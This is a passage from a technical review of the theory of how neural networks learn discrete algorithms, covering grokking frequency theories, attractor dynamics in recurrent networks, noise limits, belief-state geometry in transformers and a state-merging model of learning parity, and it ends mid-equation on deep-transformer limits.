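$$\mathcal E(w) = \tfrac12\big\|\tilde Y^{\top}\sigma(Xw)\big\|^2,$$

where $X$ contains the inputs and $\tilde Y$ the answers with their average removed. The energy measures how strongly the neuron's output correlates with the answers. For a squaring activation and an odd modulus $M$, Tian proved that every peak is a single frequency and that all the peaks have the same height, $M/16$. For an even modulus, the pattern that alternates between $+1$ and $-1$ has a peak twice as high. Once some neurons have found their frequencies, the error shifts towards the frequencies that are still missing. With too little data, peaks that don't generalise replace the useful ones.

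On this account, features should form sooner if the output layer starts at exactly zero, because the signal it sends back then contains no noise from its own random weights. They did form sooner in experiments with three moduli, and the speed-up was as large as tenfold in deeper networks. In this theory, the late signal is also proportional to the weight decay and shrinks as the network gets wider. At infinite width the signal vanishes and the features never change, so learning features requires a finite width. That result depends on how the weights scale with width, and under a mean-field scaling the features would still change at infinite width.

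He and colleagues also divide grokking into three stages. In their account, the network first memorises through a distorted version of the lottery. Weight decay then removes the leftover noise and sharpens the waves over the other two stages.

### Are the chosen frequencies a matter of chance?

For a prime modulus and the usual encoding, nothing in the task favours one frequency over another, because multiplying every symbol by the same nonzero number turns one frequency into another and leaves the addition table unchanged.

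In a wide network this randomness mostly averages out. The 512 neurons that He and colleagues trained with $p=23$ together covered all 11 frequencies. If each neuron's frequency had been assigned at random, the probability of missing any would have been less than one in $10^{20}$. A theory can therefore predict the whole set of frequencies without predicting any single neuron's frequency. But the transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied used only five frequencies out of 56. The theories here all describe a single hidden layer, and they don't explain why a transformer uses only five frequencies or which five it uses.

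| Account | Loss | Training | Training sums | Width | What decides the frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin and colleagues | squared error | noisy flow at equilibrium | all | infinite | nothing, all are equivalent |
| Kunin and colleagues | squared error | flow from vanishing weights | all | finite | the encoding |
| *Probability-Signature Dynamics* | cross-entropy | flow with small weights | all, plus random error | finite | starting weights |
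| He and colleagues | cross-entropy | flow with small weights | all | finite | starting weights |
| Tian | squared error | flow in separate stages | all, or a large enough sample | large but finite | starting weights |

### Optimisers and loss spikes

Every theory in the table replaces training steps with a smooth flow, whereas most grokking experiments use Adam or AdamW, and this difference matters for timing. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* notes that AdamW needs about 1,000 times as much weight decay as Adam to give similar results, so a developer can't predict which waves will survive by putting the weight decay from a real run into the formula $\lambda/C$. The test at $p=7$ doesn't show whether discrete steps matter, because the real network and the approximate flow both used steps of 0.2.

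Finite steps can also make the loss spike, and the paper cites 2022 work by Thilak and colleagues linking grokking to instabilities in adaptive optimisers. The equation for $z$ suggests how a spike could change when grokking happens. In the example with $\lambda=0.009$, a wave that starts at 0.010 needs 256 units of time. If a spike raises it to 0.012 at the start, it needs only 154. If a spike lowers it to 0.0085, it never grows, and a different frequency may take over that neuron. Without weight decay, the same increase only shortens the wait from 100 to 83, so spikes should matter most when weight decay is close to the threshold. One could test this by repeating a run from the same starting weights with smaller and smaller steps. If spikes determine when grokking happens, it should move to a different training time, measured as step size times number of steps, once the spikes disappear.

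## How continuous states can stand for discrete ones

A network that adds modulo 59 computes each answer once, so small errors in its logits don't matter as long as the correct answer still has the largest logit. A recurrent network feeds its state back into itself at every symbol, so an error that is harmless at one step may grow over the next thousand. To act as a parity automaton, the network has to keep correcting errors in its state.

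### A memory with one neuron

A recurrent network with constant input applies the same map at every step, $h_{t+1} = F(h_t)$, so it is a dynamical system. A fixed point is a state $h^*$ with $F(h^*) = h^*$. It is stable if all nearby states move towards it and unstable if some move away. A stable fixed point is the simplest kind of attractor, and its basin is the set of starting states that converge to it.

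The smallest useful example has one neuron:

$$h_{t+1} = \tanh(w\,h_t + u_t).$$

With no input ($u=0$), zero is always a fixed point, and the slope of the map there is $w$. If $w$ is between 0 and 1, every state shrinks towards zero, so the neuron's earlier state is lost. If $w$ is greater than 1, zero becomes unstable and a stable fixed point appears on each side of it, so the sign of $h$ stores one bit. For $w = 2$, the stable points are at $\pm0.958$, where the slope is only 0.17, so each step removes about five-sixths of any small error.

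The disturbance needed to flip the bit depends on how long it lasts. A single pulse $u$ has to make $2(0.958)+u$ negative, so it must be below $-1.92$. A sustained input can be much weaker. The upper fixed point disappears when its slope reaches 1, which happens at $h = \sqrt{1-1/w} = 0.707$. The corresponding input is $\operatorname{artanh}(0.707) - 2(0.707) = -0.533$, so disturbances smaller than 0.533 in magnitude can continue indefinitely without flipping the bit.

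This neuron can store EVEN or ODD, but computing parity takes more than one neuron. Reading a 1 must swap the two states, and reading a 0 must leave them unchanged. If $w$ is positive, a larger $h$ always leads to a larger next $h$, so no input can swap the states. If $w$ is negative, a larger $h$ always leads to a smaller next $h$, so no input can leave both unchanged.

### Finding the states of a trained network

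In a network with a thousand neurons, running the dynamics forwards finds attractors and running them backwards finds points that repel in every direction. Neither finds saddles, which in this setting are network states that attract along most directions and repel along a few. Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, solved this for networks that run in continuous time, $dx/dt = F(x)$, by minimising

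$$q(x) = \tfrac12\,|F(x)|^2.$$

The function $q$ is zero exactly at the fixed points, stable or unstable. The search also finds slow points, where $q$ is small but not zero and the state barely moves during the task.

Sussillo and Barak searched for fixed points in a network of 1,000 neurons trained as a three-bit flip-flop. Each of three inputs occasionally sends a brief pulse of $+1$ or $-1$, and the matching output must hold the sign of the latest pulse. Searches from 600 states found 26 fixed points. Eight were attractors, one for each combination of three bits. Sixteen were saddles with a single unstable direction, and the other two had four unstable directions and no obvious use. As Sussillo and Barak gradually strengthened a pulse, the network's state passed closer and closer to a saddle and then crossed to the attractor for the next memory. *Trainability, Expressivity and Interpretability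 in Gated Neural ODEs* (2023) reports eight stable fixed points in several other architectures that learned the task well.

Three separate one-neuron memories would have 27 fixed points in total, because each neuron has three. Eight would be attractors, and 12 would be saddles with one unstable direction. The trained network stores the same eight memories but arranges its saddles differently, sometimes with more than one between the same two memories. The eight-state automaton therefore describes how the network responds to normal pulses, but doesn't determine how it will respond to a half-strength pulse. *Interpreting recurrent neural networks behaviour via excitable network attractors* (2018) adds this information by connecting stable points through saddles and giving each connection a threshold.

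The search starts from states the network visits in normal use, so it can miss an attractor that only a rare input leads to. A discrete state also doesn't have to be a fixed point. In *On the Dynamics of Learning Time-Aware Behavior with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2023), networks trained on a periodic task had only unstable fixed points, and their hidden states circled these points. A correct parity network behaves similarly when it reads a long run of 1s, because it has to alternate between two states.

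### When the automaton is exact

*DTRNN based on sigmoid units*, a chapter of an online textbook on discrete-time recurrent networks, gives conditions under which a network behaves as a finite automaton. Each automaton state $q_i$ gets its own region $X_i$ of network states, and no two regions overlap. The network must start in the right region and give the right output throughout each region. For every symbol $\sigma$ that takes the automaton from $q_j$ to $q_i$, the network must satisfy

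$$F_\sigma(X_j) \subseteq X_i.$$

If the network starts in the right region and each step takes it from the right region to the right next region, it is correct on strings of any length. A finite number of checks establishes this worst-case guarantee.

For the computation to survive disturbances, the regions must also have gaps between them, and each must map strictly inside the next. In the one-neuron memory with $w=2$, the region from 0.8 to 1 maps to the range from 0.92 to 0.96, which leaves a margin on each side to absorb noise and small changes to $w$. According to the same chapter, *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation, with Application to Recurrent Neural Networks* (Casey, 1996) showed that any network that robustly computes like a finite automaton must organise its states into separate closed regions of this kind.

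*Exact Solutions and Topological Phase Transitions to Boolean Logic in Minimal RNNs* (Anselmi, 2026) gives two examples of RNNs that add binary numbers, one with a gap and one without. Both work column by column, as on paper, and must store whether to carry a 1. In the one without a gap, the memory follows $h \to \tanh(h)$ whenever a column contains a single 1. The sign of $h$ stores the carry and never changes in exact arithmetic, so the carry is never lost. But after $t$ such columns $h$ shrinks to roughly $\sqrt{3/(2t)}$, which is about 0.12 after 100 columns and 0.04 after 1,000. At that point, a disturbance of 0.04 can erase the carry.

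The robust example has two tanh neurons, and only the combination $Z = -0.4h_1 - 0.25h_2$ affects the next step. A value of $Z$ between $-0.058$ and 0.015 means "no carry", and a value between 0.21 and 0.283 means "carry". Anselmi computed where each region goes:

| Carry before | 1s in the column | Range of $Z$ afterwards | Carry after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.012 to 0.006 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | −0.049 to −0.038 | 0 |
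| 0 | 2 | 0.215 to 0.276 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.051 to −0.035 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.226 to 0.277 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.216 to 0.244 | 1 |

Every range lies inside the correct region, at least 0.005 from its edge, and the output bit is right in all six cases. The network therefore adds numbers of any length without error, even if an error shifts $Z$ by up to 0.005 at every step. Rounding errors in 32-bit arithmetic are thousands of times smaller.

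### What precision and noise allow

Some networks use their continuous states to do more than a finite automaton can. *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets* (Siegelmann and Sontag, 1992) proves that a finite recurrent network with rational weights can simulate any Turing machine, given unlimited precision. The network stores a stack, a list that grows and shrinks only at the top, in the base-4 digits of one neuron's activation. The digit 1 stands for a 0 and the digit 3 for a 1, so the stack 1, 0, 1 becomes 0.313 in base 4, or 0.859 in decimal. To add a symbol, the network divides the number by four and adds a new first digit. Switching the twentieth symbol between 0 and 1 changes the activation by only about $2\times10^{-12}$, and a 32-bit floating-point number has room for about 12 symbols.

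Maass and Orponen (1998) showed in *On the effect of analog noise in discrete-time analog computations* that even arbitrarily small amounts of noise remove this extra power, leaving such systems no more powerful than finite automata. They also proved that a recurrent network can implement any finite automaton with perfect reliability if the noise never exceeds some small limit. They found a mistake in Casey's earlier proof that networks with this kind of noise are no more powerful than finite automata. Casey had assumed that a bounded region has room for only finitely many separate pieces with nonempty interiors, but infinitely many can fit. For example, the intervals from 1/3 to 1/2, from 1/5 to 1/4, from 1/7 to 1/6 and so on all lie between 0 and 1. Casey's claim was still true, and Maass and Orponen proved it by their own method.

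Robust exact automata were known to exist long before 2026. Anselmi adds a very small network with moderate weights and explicit margins, close to a solution that training found. The paper also claims that suitable training inevitably reaches an exact solution, because such solutions fill open regions of weight space. This doesn't follow, since an open region can be tiny or hard for gradient descent to reach. The proof covers weights that Anselmi simplified by hand after training. The evidence for the trained networks is extensive testing, which included every sum of numbers up to 14 bits and found no errors.

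Gaussian noise has no upper limit, and it does much more damage than bounded noise. Maass and Sontag, in *A Precise Characterization of the Class of Languages Recognized by Neural Nets*, proved that a recurrent network with such noise can't even report reliably whether a string began with a 0. For long strings, its answer can depend only on the last few symbols, so it can't compute parity either. At every step, the noise has a probability of at least $c$ of sending the network to a state unrelated to its previous one. After $r$ steps, at most a fraction $(1-c)^r$ of the difference between two histories remains. This fraction must be at least 0.8 for the network to be right 90 per cent of the time. If $c$ is 0.001, that holds for at most 223 symbols.

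The limit rises to 223 million symbols if $c$ is one in a billion, so a task that is impossible in general may still be practical for every string that anyone uses. In the one-neuron memory, flips quickly become rarer as $w$ grows. If the input noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 and $w=2$, a single pulse has about a one-in-16,000 chance of flipping the bit, and several smaller pulses in a row can also flip it. With $w=4$, the chance for a single pulse falls to about one in $10^{15}$. The discrete description is then an approximation that holds only for a limited time, and whether that is long enough depends on the length of the task.

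### Counters that blur

The simplest counter has no attractors. Removing the tanh and setting $w=1$ gives $h_{t+1} = h_t + u_t$, where each relevant symbol adds 1. Without input, every value of $h$ is a fixed point and none attracts its neighbours, so the counter holds every value equally well but errors never shrink. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 at each step adds up to a typical error of 0.5 after 2,500 steps, which is enough for the count to round to the wrong number.

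If training produces $w = 0.999$ instead of 1, the count shrinks by 0.1 per cent at each step, so the fixed points become slow points. Larger counts become wrong sooner. A stored 20 falls below 19.5 after 26 steps, while a stored 2 takes 288 steps to fall below 1.5.

Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025), in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, found a similar pattern in trained recurrent networks. The networks received between 1 and 20 tokens and then had to produce the same number of response tokens. To test for a stored count, the researchers looked for a set of directions in the network's state, replaced the part of the state along those directions with the corresponding part from another run, and checked whether the network then produced the number of tokens implied by the swapped count. This often worked, but accuracy fell smoothly as the numbers and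 the difference between the two counts grew, which would not happen with a discrete counter whose errors did not depend on the number's size.

A leak is only one possible explanation. Grant and colleagues point out another, which is that networks get more training on small numbers because they pass through them on the way to every large one. They didn't test which cause matters. Their networks solved the original task more than 99 per cent of the time, so you couldn't detect the grading from accuracy alone.

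Their experiments also show how easy it is to assign the wrong discrete program to a network. In one version of the task, the same token served for both the examples and the responses. When the researchers allowed any invertible linear change of coordinates, some of these networks matched two different programs equally well, with over 95 per cent accuracy for both. One program keeps a single count that rises and then falls, and the other keeps two rising counts. Both can match because the single count is the difference between the other two. When the researchers allowed only rotations, the networks matched neither program well. Small two-layer transformers didn't store a running count, and mostly recomputed it from the earlier tokens at every step.

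### Networks that store beliefs

Sometimes the data come from a discrete machine but the best predictor has to be continuous. A hidden Markov model is a machine with finitely many states that moves between them at random and emits symbols. An observer sees only the symbols, so the most it can know is a probability for each state. If the row vector $\eta$ holds these probabilities, seeing the symbol $x$ changes them to

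$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf 1},$$

where each entry of $T^{(x)}$ is the probability of emitting $x$ while moving from one given state to another, and $\mathbf 1$ is a column of ones. This is Bayes' rule, and $\eta$ is called the belief state.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, give the example of a machine that emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, and repeats. At first, an observer considers all three states equally likely. After seeing a 1, the observer gives probability 2/3 to its being the fixed 1 and 1/3 to its being the random bit. If the next bit is also a 1, it must be the random bit. From then on the observer always knows the state, and a three-state description is exact.

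With other machines, the observer never becomes certain of the hidden state. One called Mess3 has three hidden states, but the observer's possible beliefs about them form a fractal inside a triangle. Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on Mess3's output and looked for a linear map from the 64 numbers in its final layer to the correct beliefs. The map reproduced the fractal. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the map's output collapsed to a point, so the regression alone had not produced the fractal. Anyone looking for three attractors in this network, one for each hidden state, would misread it.

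In Mess3, beliefs closely match next-symbol probabilities, so a second experiment used a machine with 36 belief states, many of which predict the same next symbol. Distances between the transformer's representations correlated more strongly with distances between beliefs ($R^2 = 0.95$) than with distances between predictions ($R^2 = 0.31$). The network therefore kept information that was useful only for predicting later symbols. *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (2025) also reports that a continuous belief geometry fits trained networks better than a model that remembers only the last three symbols.

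The ideal beliefs, too, only approximate what a trained transformer represents. Farrugia-Roberts (2026), in *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, trained small transformers on Mess3 for longer. The error in the decoded beliefs fell smoothly for about 30 million steps. In the one run that continued to 100 million, the error later rose a little and levelled off. A finite transformer can't compute the exact beliefs, so this one may have been converging on a nearby solution that it can compute.

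Beliefs also appear in language models not trained on these machines. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, gave six open models long strings of letters from 40 hidden Markov models. Linear maps recovered the beliefs with a peak $R^2$ of 0.83 to 0.99. However, Qwen3.5-9B's outputs were typically only about as accurate as a predictor that uses the last three to five symbols, although the model's intermediate layers held enough information to do better.

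The evidence from ordinary-looking text is weaker. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) describes text with a hidden variable that moves around a ring of eight states. In some layers, the average activations for the eight states lay in ring order, but the distances between them correlated at only 0.45 with distances along the ring. The order could partly come from short-term memory, because the previous state is always a neighbour. The ring was not the main pattern in the activations, probably because the hidden variable mattered little for predicting the text.

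### Layers that turn angles into bits

So far the inputs have been symbols. Brandon, Chadwick and Pellegrino (2025), in *Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds*, trained networks on two angles. Each angle counts as 1 on one half of the circle and 0 on the other, and the network must output the XOR of the two bits. They measured how far a hidden layer's activations $z$ move when an angle $\theta$ changes slightly, using $|\partial z/\partial\theta|$ and the corresponding products for pairs of angles.

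The hidden layer stretched the space near the boundaries between 0 and 1 and compressed it elsewhere, and the output layer applied the logic. A single neuron, $\tanh(3\sin\theta)$, shows the effect. Its output changes by 3 units per radian at the boundary, $\theta=0$, but by only 0.12 units per radian at 45 degrees, so the output is close to $+1$ or $-1$ for most angles.

How a network divides the two jobs depends on its architecture and training. A network with only one hidden layer solved XOR about as well but mixed the two jobs. Networks in the rich regime gave correct answers for a block of angles left out of training, while networks in the lazy regime did not.

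A layer like this cannot produce discrete outputs for every input, because it is a continuous function on a connected space of angles. Some angles near each boundary must produce intermediate values. An automaton avoids this problem because its input symbols are already separate. A guarantee for continuous inputs must either exclude a strip around each boundary or include a proof that the computation that follows can handle the intermediate values produced there.

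### Telling the cases apart

Clustering a network's recorded states and noting the transitions between clusters always produces some finite machine, even if the states lie along a continuous line or represent beliefs. A better test is to push the state a small distance towards another state and let the network continue. If the states are separate attractors, the effect of the push fades within a few steps and later answers stay the same. If they lie along a line, the effect persists. If they represent beliefs, the push immediately changes the predicted probabilities, but its effect may then fade as new symbols provide more evidence.

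Balcells and colleagues ran a similar test by overwriting the part of the activations that encodes the belief. Writing in the correct belief left predictions about as good as before, but writing in an unrelated one made them much worse, so the models use the encoded belief to make predictions.

Passing such a test doesn't prove that an automaton is exact, because the test covers only the pushes and strings tried. Proving it requires checking where the network sends whole regions of states. Anselmi had to check six ranges of a single number, but in a network with a thousand neurons the regions may have a thousand dimensions.

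## How training merges states into a finite automaton

Van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, found that training a recurrent network sometimes produces a finite automaton in its continuous hidden states, even when the training strings are short enough to memorise. They trained a network to report the running parity of a stream of bits, which, unlike sparse parity, depends on every bit. Trained on all strings up to length 10, the network stayed correct at length 10,000. They explain this result with a differential equation for the distance between two hidden states.

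### Reading an automaton off the hidden states

Van Rossem and Saxe trained the network, which had 100 ReLU neurons and small initial weights, using minibatch gradient descent without momentum or weight decay. To extract an automaton, they fed it every training string and recorded the hidden vector at the end of each. Each distinct vector is a state, the next symbol determines the transition, and the output layer gives the state's output. Two strings that lead to the same vector share a state, because the network will respond identically to any symbols that follow. In practice, they merged vectors closer together than 1 per cent of the standard deviation of the representations.

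Merrill and Tsilivis (2022), in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, used a similar method on networks that had learned to recognise strings such as "ababab". With a loose cutoff, the extracted automaton accepted only the empty string, while a strict cutoff gave a correct automaton with many redundant states. The automata also tended to shrink when training continued after the network had reached perfect accuracy, so Merrill and Tsilivis suggested that gradient training might itself merge states.

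Van Rossem and Saxe extracted an automaton at every epoch. The automaton had few states at first, because small weights put all the hidden vectors close together. It then grew into a complete tree, with a separate state for each string (2,047 states, counting the empty string). At about the time the training loss reached zero, the tree's states merged. Once every transition led back to an existing state, the automaton was finite, and the error dropped simultaneously for long strings of all lengths.

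### An equation for two hidden states

Suppose two strings should produce the same output and the network already gets one right. Moving the other string's hidden vector towards that string's vector also moves its output towards the right answer, because the output depends continuously on the hidden vector. Merging the two vectors can therefore be the quickest way to reduce the loss.

To make this precise, take two strings with hidden vectors $h_1$ and $h_2$, and let $N$ be the number of continuations that follow both in the training data. For each continuation $i$, a smooth map takes the hidden vector to the final output. The model ignores the network's actual weights and lets gradient flow adjust the two vectors and the $N$ maps freely. If the vectors are close, a linear map with slope matrix $D_i$ can replace each smooth one. Write $\delta = h_2-h_1$ for the gap between the vectors, $D_i\delta$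 for the gap between the outputs, and $\Delta_i$ for the gap between the correct outputs. Gradient flow on the squared error gives

$$\dot\delta = -\frac{1}{4\tau_h}\big\langle D_i^\top(D_i\delta-\Delta_i)\big\rangle,\qquad \dot D_i = -\frac{1}{4N\tau_y}(D_i\delta-\Delta_i)\,\delta^\top,$$

where the brackets average over continuations, and $1/\tau_h$ and $1/\tau_y$ are the effective learning rates of the vectors and the maps. Van Rossem and Saxe assume that the vectors move straight towards or away from each other. Three numbers are then enough: the squared distance $r=\|\delta\|^2$, the average squared output gap $s=\langle\|D_i\delta\|^2\rangle$, and an alignment term $w=\langle\|D_i\delta\|^2-(D_i\delta)\cdot\Delta_i\rangle$. They obey

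$$\dot r = -\frac{w}{2\tau_h},\qquad \dot s = -\frac w2\Big(\frac{r}{N\tau_y}+\frac{s}{\tau_h r}\Big),$$

$$\dot w = -\frac{r}{4N\tau_y}\big(3w-s+\langle\|\Delta_i\|^2\rangle\big)-\frac{w}{4\tau_h r}(s+w).$$

The ratio $s/r$ measures how steeply the outputs change between the two vectors. The first two equations imply that

$$A = r-\frac{N\tau_y}{\tau_h}\,\frac{s}{r}$$

stays constant throughout training. If the strings agree on every future output, all the $\Delta_i$ are zero, so $w=s$ and the system reduces to

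$$\dot r = \frac{1}{2N\tau_y}\,r\,(A-r).$$

This is the logistic equation, as in the two-layer linear network. The output gap is a product of distance and steepness, and training can remove it by bringing either to zero. If $A$ is positive, the maps become flat and the squared distance settles at $A$. If $A$ is negative, the distance goes to zero and the states merge.

For example, let $r$ start at 1 and let $N\tau_y/\tau_h=1$. If $s/r$ starts at 0.5, then $A=0.5$ and the vectors stay apart. If $s/r$ starts at 2, then $A=-1$, and the distance falls to 1 per cent of its initial value after 8.5 time units of $2N\tau_y$ each. The distance keeps falling exponentially but never reaches zero.

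If the strings disagree on some continuation, the squared distance settles at

$$r_\infty = \frac A2+\sqrt{\frac{A^2}{4}+\frac{N\tau_y}{\tau_h}\langle\|\Delta_i\|^2\rangle},$$

which is always positive, so these strings never merge completely.

### The merger condition

To turn $A<0$ into a condition on training, suppose that each application of the untrained recurrent map shrinks squared distances by a factor $G<1$ on average. If the shorter of the two strings has length $m$, the initial squared distance is roughly proportional to $G^m$. If the shortest continuation has length $n$, the initial value of $s/r$ is roughly proportional to $G^n$. Two states therefore merge if they agree on all future outputs and

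$$C < N\,G^{\,n-m},$$

where $C$ is an unknown constant that depends on the architecture.

More data helps the states merge because the $N$ maps share the output error. Flattening all of them takes longer as $N$ grows, while moving the two vectors helps every continuation at once. Smaller initial weights help because the vectors start closer together.

The condition also favours long strings, but only if the initial weights are small enough. With every string up to length 10 in the training data, a longer string has fewer continuations. For two strings of the same length $m$, with $n=0$ for the empty continuation:

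| Length $m$ | Continuations $N$ | $N/G^m$ for $G=0.1$ | $N/G^m$ for $G=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 2,046 |
| 4 | 127 | 1.27 million | 2,032 |
| 7 | 15 | 150 million | 1,920 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 billion | 1,024 |

At $G=0.1$, long strings meet the condition far more easily than short ones. At $G=0.5$, the advantage disappears.

### How well the predictions held up

In the parity experiment, 103,460 pairs of hidden states merged, and every pair agreed on all future outputs. About half of all pairs of strings have different parity, so indiscriminate merging would have produced tens of thousands of exceptions.

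Parity is an easy test, however, because two strings with different parity disagree on *every* continuation. The experiment therefore contains no pairs that agree on nearly everything, which would be harder to tell apart. With $N=1{,}023$, equal learning rates, vectors that start very close together, an initial $s/r$ of 1, and correct outputs coded as $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, the formula for $r_\infty$ gives a final distance of 1.41 between two strings that disagree on every continuation. If they disagree on only one, the distance is 0.04, and it shrinks like $1/\sqrt N$. An extraction with a fixed cutoff could therefore merge two states that differ only on a rare continuation.

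The other predictions also held, at least qualitatively. States merged only when the shorter string exceeded a certain length. When van Rossem and Saxe varied the amount of data and the initial weights, every network fitted its training set, but accuracy on strings of length 100 went from chance to perfect across a sharp boundary. With too little data or initial weights that were too large, the network kept its tree. Because $C$ is unknown, the theory predicts that this boundary exists and which way it slopes, but not where it lies.

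The trained network had far more than the two states that parity needs. Short strings often kept their own states, and many pairs of longer strings that could have merged stayed separate, possibly because they never came close enough during training to interact. A standard minimisation algorithm reduced the extracted automaton to the two-state one, so the extra states didn't affect the answers.

Van Rossem and Saxe found similar behaviour when they repeated the experiments on randomly generated automata with up to seven states, where different states can agree on some continuations. Networks with tanh neurons also behaved similarly, as did networks with a jump in the output map, although their training was noisier. Two further checks supported the model. The average distance between hidden vectors never fell during training, so the states did not merge merely because the whole space shrank.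 For pairs that merged, the linear term in the output maps was on average at least ten times as large as the next term.

### Why the tree comes first

The equation above can't explain the growth of the tree, because it only allows the distance between two agreeing states to fall. Van Rossem and Saxe therefore used a second model with nine variables, in which the two vectors can drift at different speeds. A string of length $n$ passes through the recurrent map $n$ times, so its gradient is a sum of $n$ terms and its vector should move about $n$ times as fast as that of a one-symbol string. When the vectors of two agreeing strings drift in the same direction, this difference in speed increases the distance between them before they eventually merge.

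In the real network, agreeing pairs did separate before merging, and did so more often when their lengths differed more. These pairs accounted for the whole drop in the number of states. But the merger condition comes from the first model and the tree from the second, so no single equation covers both phases yet.

### From finitely many states to every length

For parity, merging can guarantee that a network is correct at every length. Suppose the network is right on every string of up to ten symbols, and each ten-symbol string leads to exactly the same hidden vector as some shorter string. Replacing the first ten symbols of any longer string with the shorter string that leads to the same vector leaves all later hidden vectors unchanged, and so the network's answer too. The correct answer also stays the same, because the network gives the right output for both the ten symbols and their replacement,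 and it computes that output from the same vector, so the two must have the same parity. Repeating the replacement eventually gives a string of at most ten symbols, on which the network is right, so it is also right on the original string.

In this argument, the output identifies the state, but this is not true of every task. Consider a machine that reads only the symbol *a* and outputs 1 when the number of *a*s leaves a remainder of 2 after division by 3. For zero to three *a*s, the correct outputs are 0, 0, 1, 0. A network that merges the state for three *a*s with the state for one gets all four right, but after a fourth *a* it outputs 1 instead of 0.

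Van Rossem and Saxe say that the learned automaton must be equivalent to the task's if the training data include all strings up to a length equal to the number of states in the task's automaton. This condition is too weak, as the example shows, where that number is 3. By a standard result, two automata with $p$ and $q$ states are equivalent if they agree on all strings up to length $p+q-2$, which is 4 in this case. If $p$ counts the learned automaton's states, redundant states increase it, so agreement must be checked on longer strings to guarantee equivalence.

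*How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* (He and Wu, 2026) proves a related result for learners in general. If a learner's decisions depend on only finitely many situations, some finite amount of experience fixes its behaviour on inputs of every length, and this amount grows with the number of spare states. A learner that uses a quantity that takes new values as inputs get longer, such as position, can fit the same data and still fail on longer inputs.

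The replacement argument also requires the vectors to be exactly equal. In the model they only approach each other, and a 1 per cent cutoff can't establish equality. A ReLU can make them merge exactly because it sends every negative input to zero, but the experiments don't show whether this happened. If a small difference remains, the replacement works only if the recurrent map keeps shrinking that difference, as it would near an attractor.

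Chung, Choi and Kim (2026) prove in *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics* that a network can't reduce errors along the directions that separate its states if its update is affine (linear plus a constant) and preserves every state exactly. Small errors can therefore add up until the states become unreadable. The researchers trained networks on sequences up to length 60 for parity, counting modulo 6 and tracking permutations of three objects. The best tanh networks had at least 90 per cent accuracy at length 1,000 on all three tasks, while most affine networks failed at shorter lengths on at least one.

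Parity was again the task least sensitive to errors. An affine map can swap EVEN and ODD by reflecting the hidden vector about the midpoint between them, so an error changes sign at each swap instead of accumulating. Several affine networks reached length 1,000 on parity this way. Success at length 10,000 is therefore weaker evidence of error correction on parity than on a harder task.

A network can pass tests at several times its training length and still fail on longer sequences. In *RNN Generalization to Omega-Regular Languages*, Pert, Alrajeh and Russo (2025) trained recurrent networks on sequences of up to length 64, using 27 tasks whose automata had 3 to 105 states. On 25 of the tasks, average accuracy from length 65 to 512 was above 98 per cent. The networks for the other two tasks were perfect well beyond length 64, and testing up to length 250 would not have distinguished them from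 the rest. They began to fail at lengths of about 300 and 345, and their accuracy fell to chance.

### Limits of the interaction model

The model covers only pairs of nearby states. It leaves out interactions among three or more states, the weights that all the maps share, noise, and regularisation. It does fairly well on the mechanism test because it specifies which states can merge, and an experimenter can inspect those states. However, it has no error bound for a finite network.

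Later work hasn't replaced it with a full theory of recurrent training. In *Sequential Group Composition*, Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026) study a broader family of tasks that includes running parity and modular addition. They prove the order in which a two-layer network learns the components of such a task, but that network reads the whole sequence at once and needs a width that grows exponentially with the sequence's length. They also construct a recurrent network that solves the task one symbol at a time, but their proofs about training don't cover it.

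The account fits transformers less well, because a standard transformer has no recurrent map that could send a merged state back to an earlier one. Van Rossem and Saxe trained a one-layer transformer on modular subtraction and counted distinct patterns during training. The number of attention patterns rose and then fell, much like the number of states in the recurrent network, but the hidden vectors did not merge. The result also depended on the cutoff for counting patterns as distinct. With a much larger or smaller cutoff, the count was either one state or all possible states at every epoch. Applying the same transformer block repeatedly doesn't guarantee correctness at every length either. In *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?* (2026), Jung, Jung and colleagues trained such a model to track 2 to 10 swaps of coloured balls, and its accuracy fell from 91 per cent at 11 to 19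 swaps to almost zero beyond 40.

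## Transformers in the limit of many layers and many tokens

A recurrent network takes one step per symbol, so it does more computation on a longer string. A transformer instead passes the whole string through a fixed number of layers. Theorists can let the number of layers go to infinity to see whether a token's representation changes smoothly through the network. They can also let the number of tokens go to infinity to see how much a single token can still affect the output when the text is very long, which matters for parity.

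### Attention and the residual stream

A transformer keeps one vector $x_i$ for each token. It is a residual network, so every layer adds a correction to this vector, and the running total is called the residual stream. Some corrections come from feed-forward blocks, small networks that work on each token separately. The others come from attention, which mixes the tokens:

$$\mathrm{Attention}(x)_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\,Vx_j,\qquad A_{ij} = \frac{e^{\beta\langle Qx_i,\,Kx_j\rangle}}{\sum_k e^{\beta\langle Qx_i,\,Kx_k\rangle}}.$$

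The matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are learned. The inner product $\langle Qx_i, Kx_j\rangle$ scores how relevant token $j$ is to token $i$, and the exponentials turn the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The output is therefore a weighted average, and a larger $\beta$ concentrates the weight on the tokens with the highest scores. A layer usually has several heads, each with its own matrices, and normalisation steps keep the vectors at a standard length.

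### Many layers

Suppose a network has $L$ layers and multiplies every correction by $\eta$. With $\eta = 1/L$, the stream follows

$$x^{\ell+1} = x^\ell+\frac1L F_\ell(x^\ell),$$

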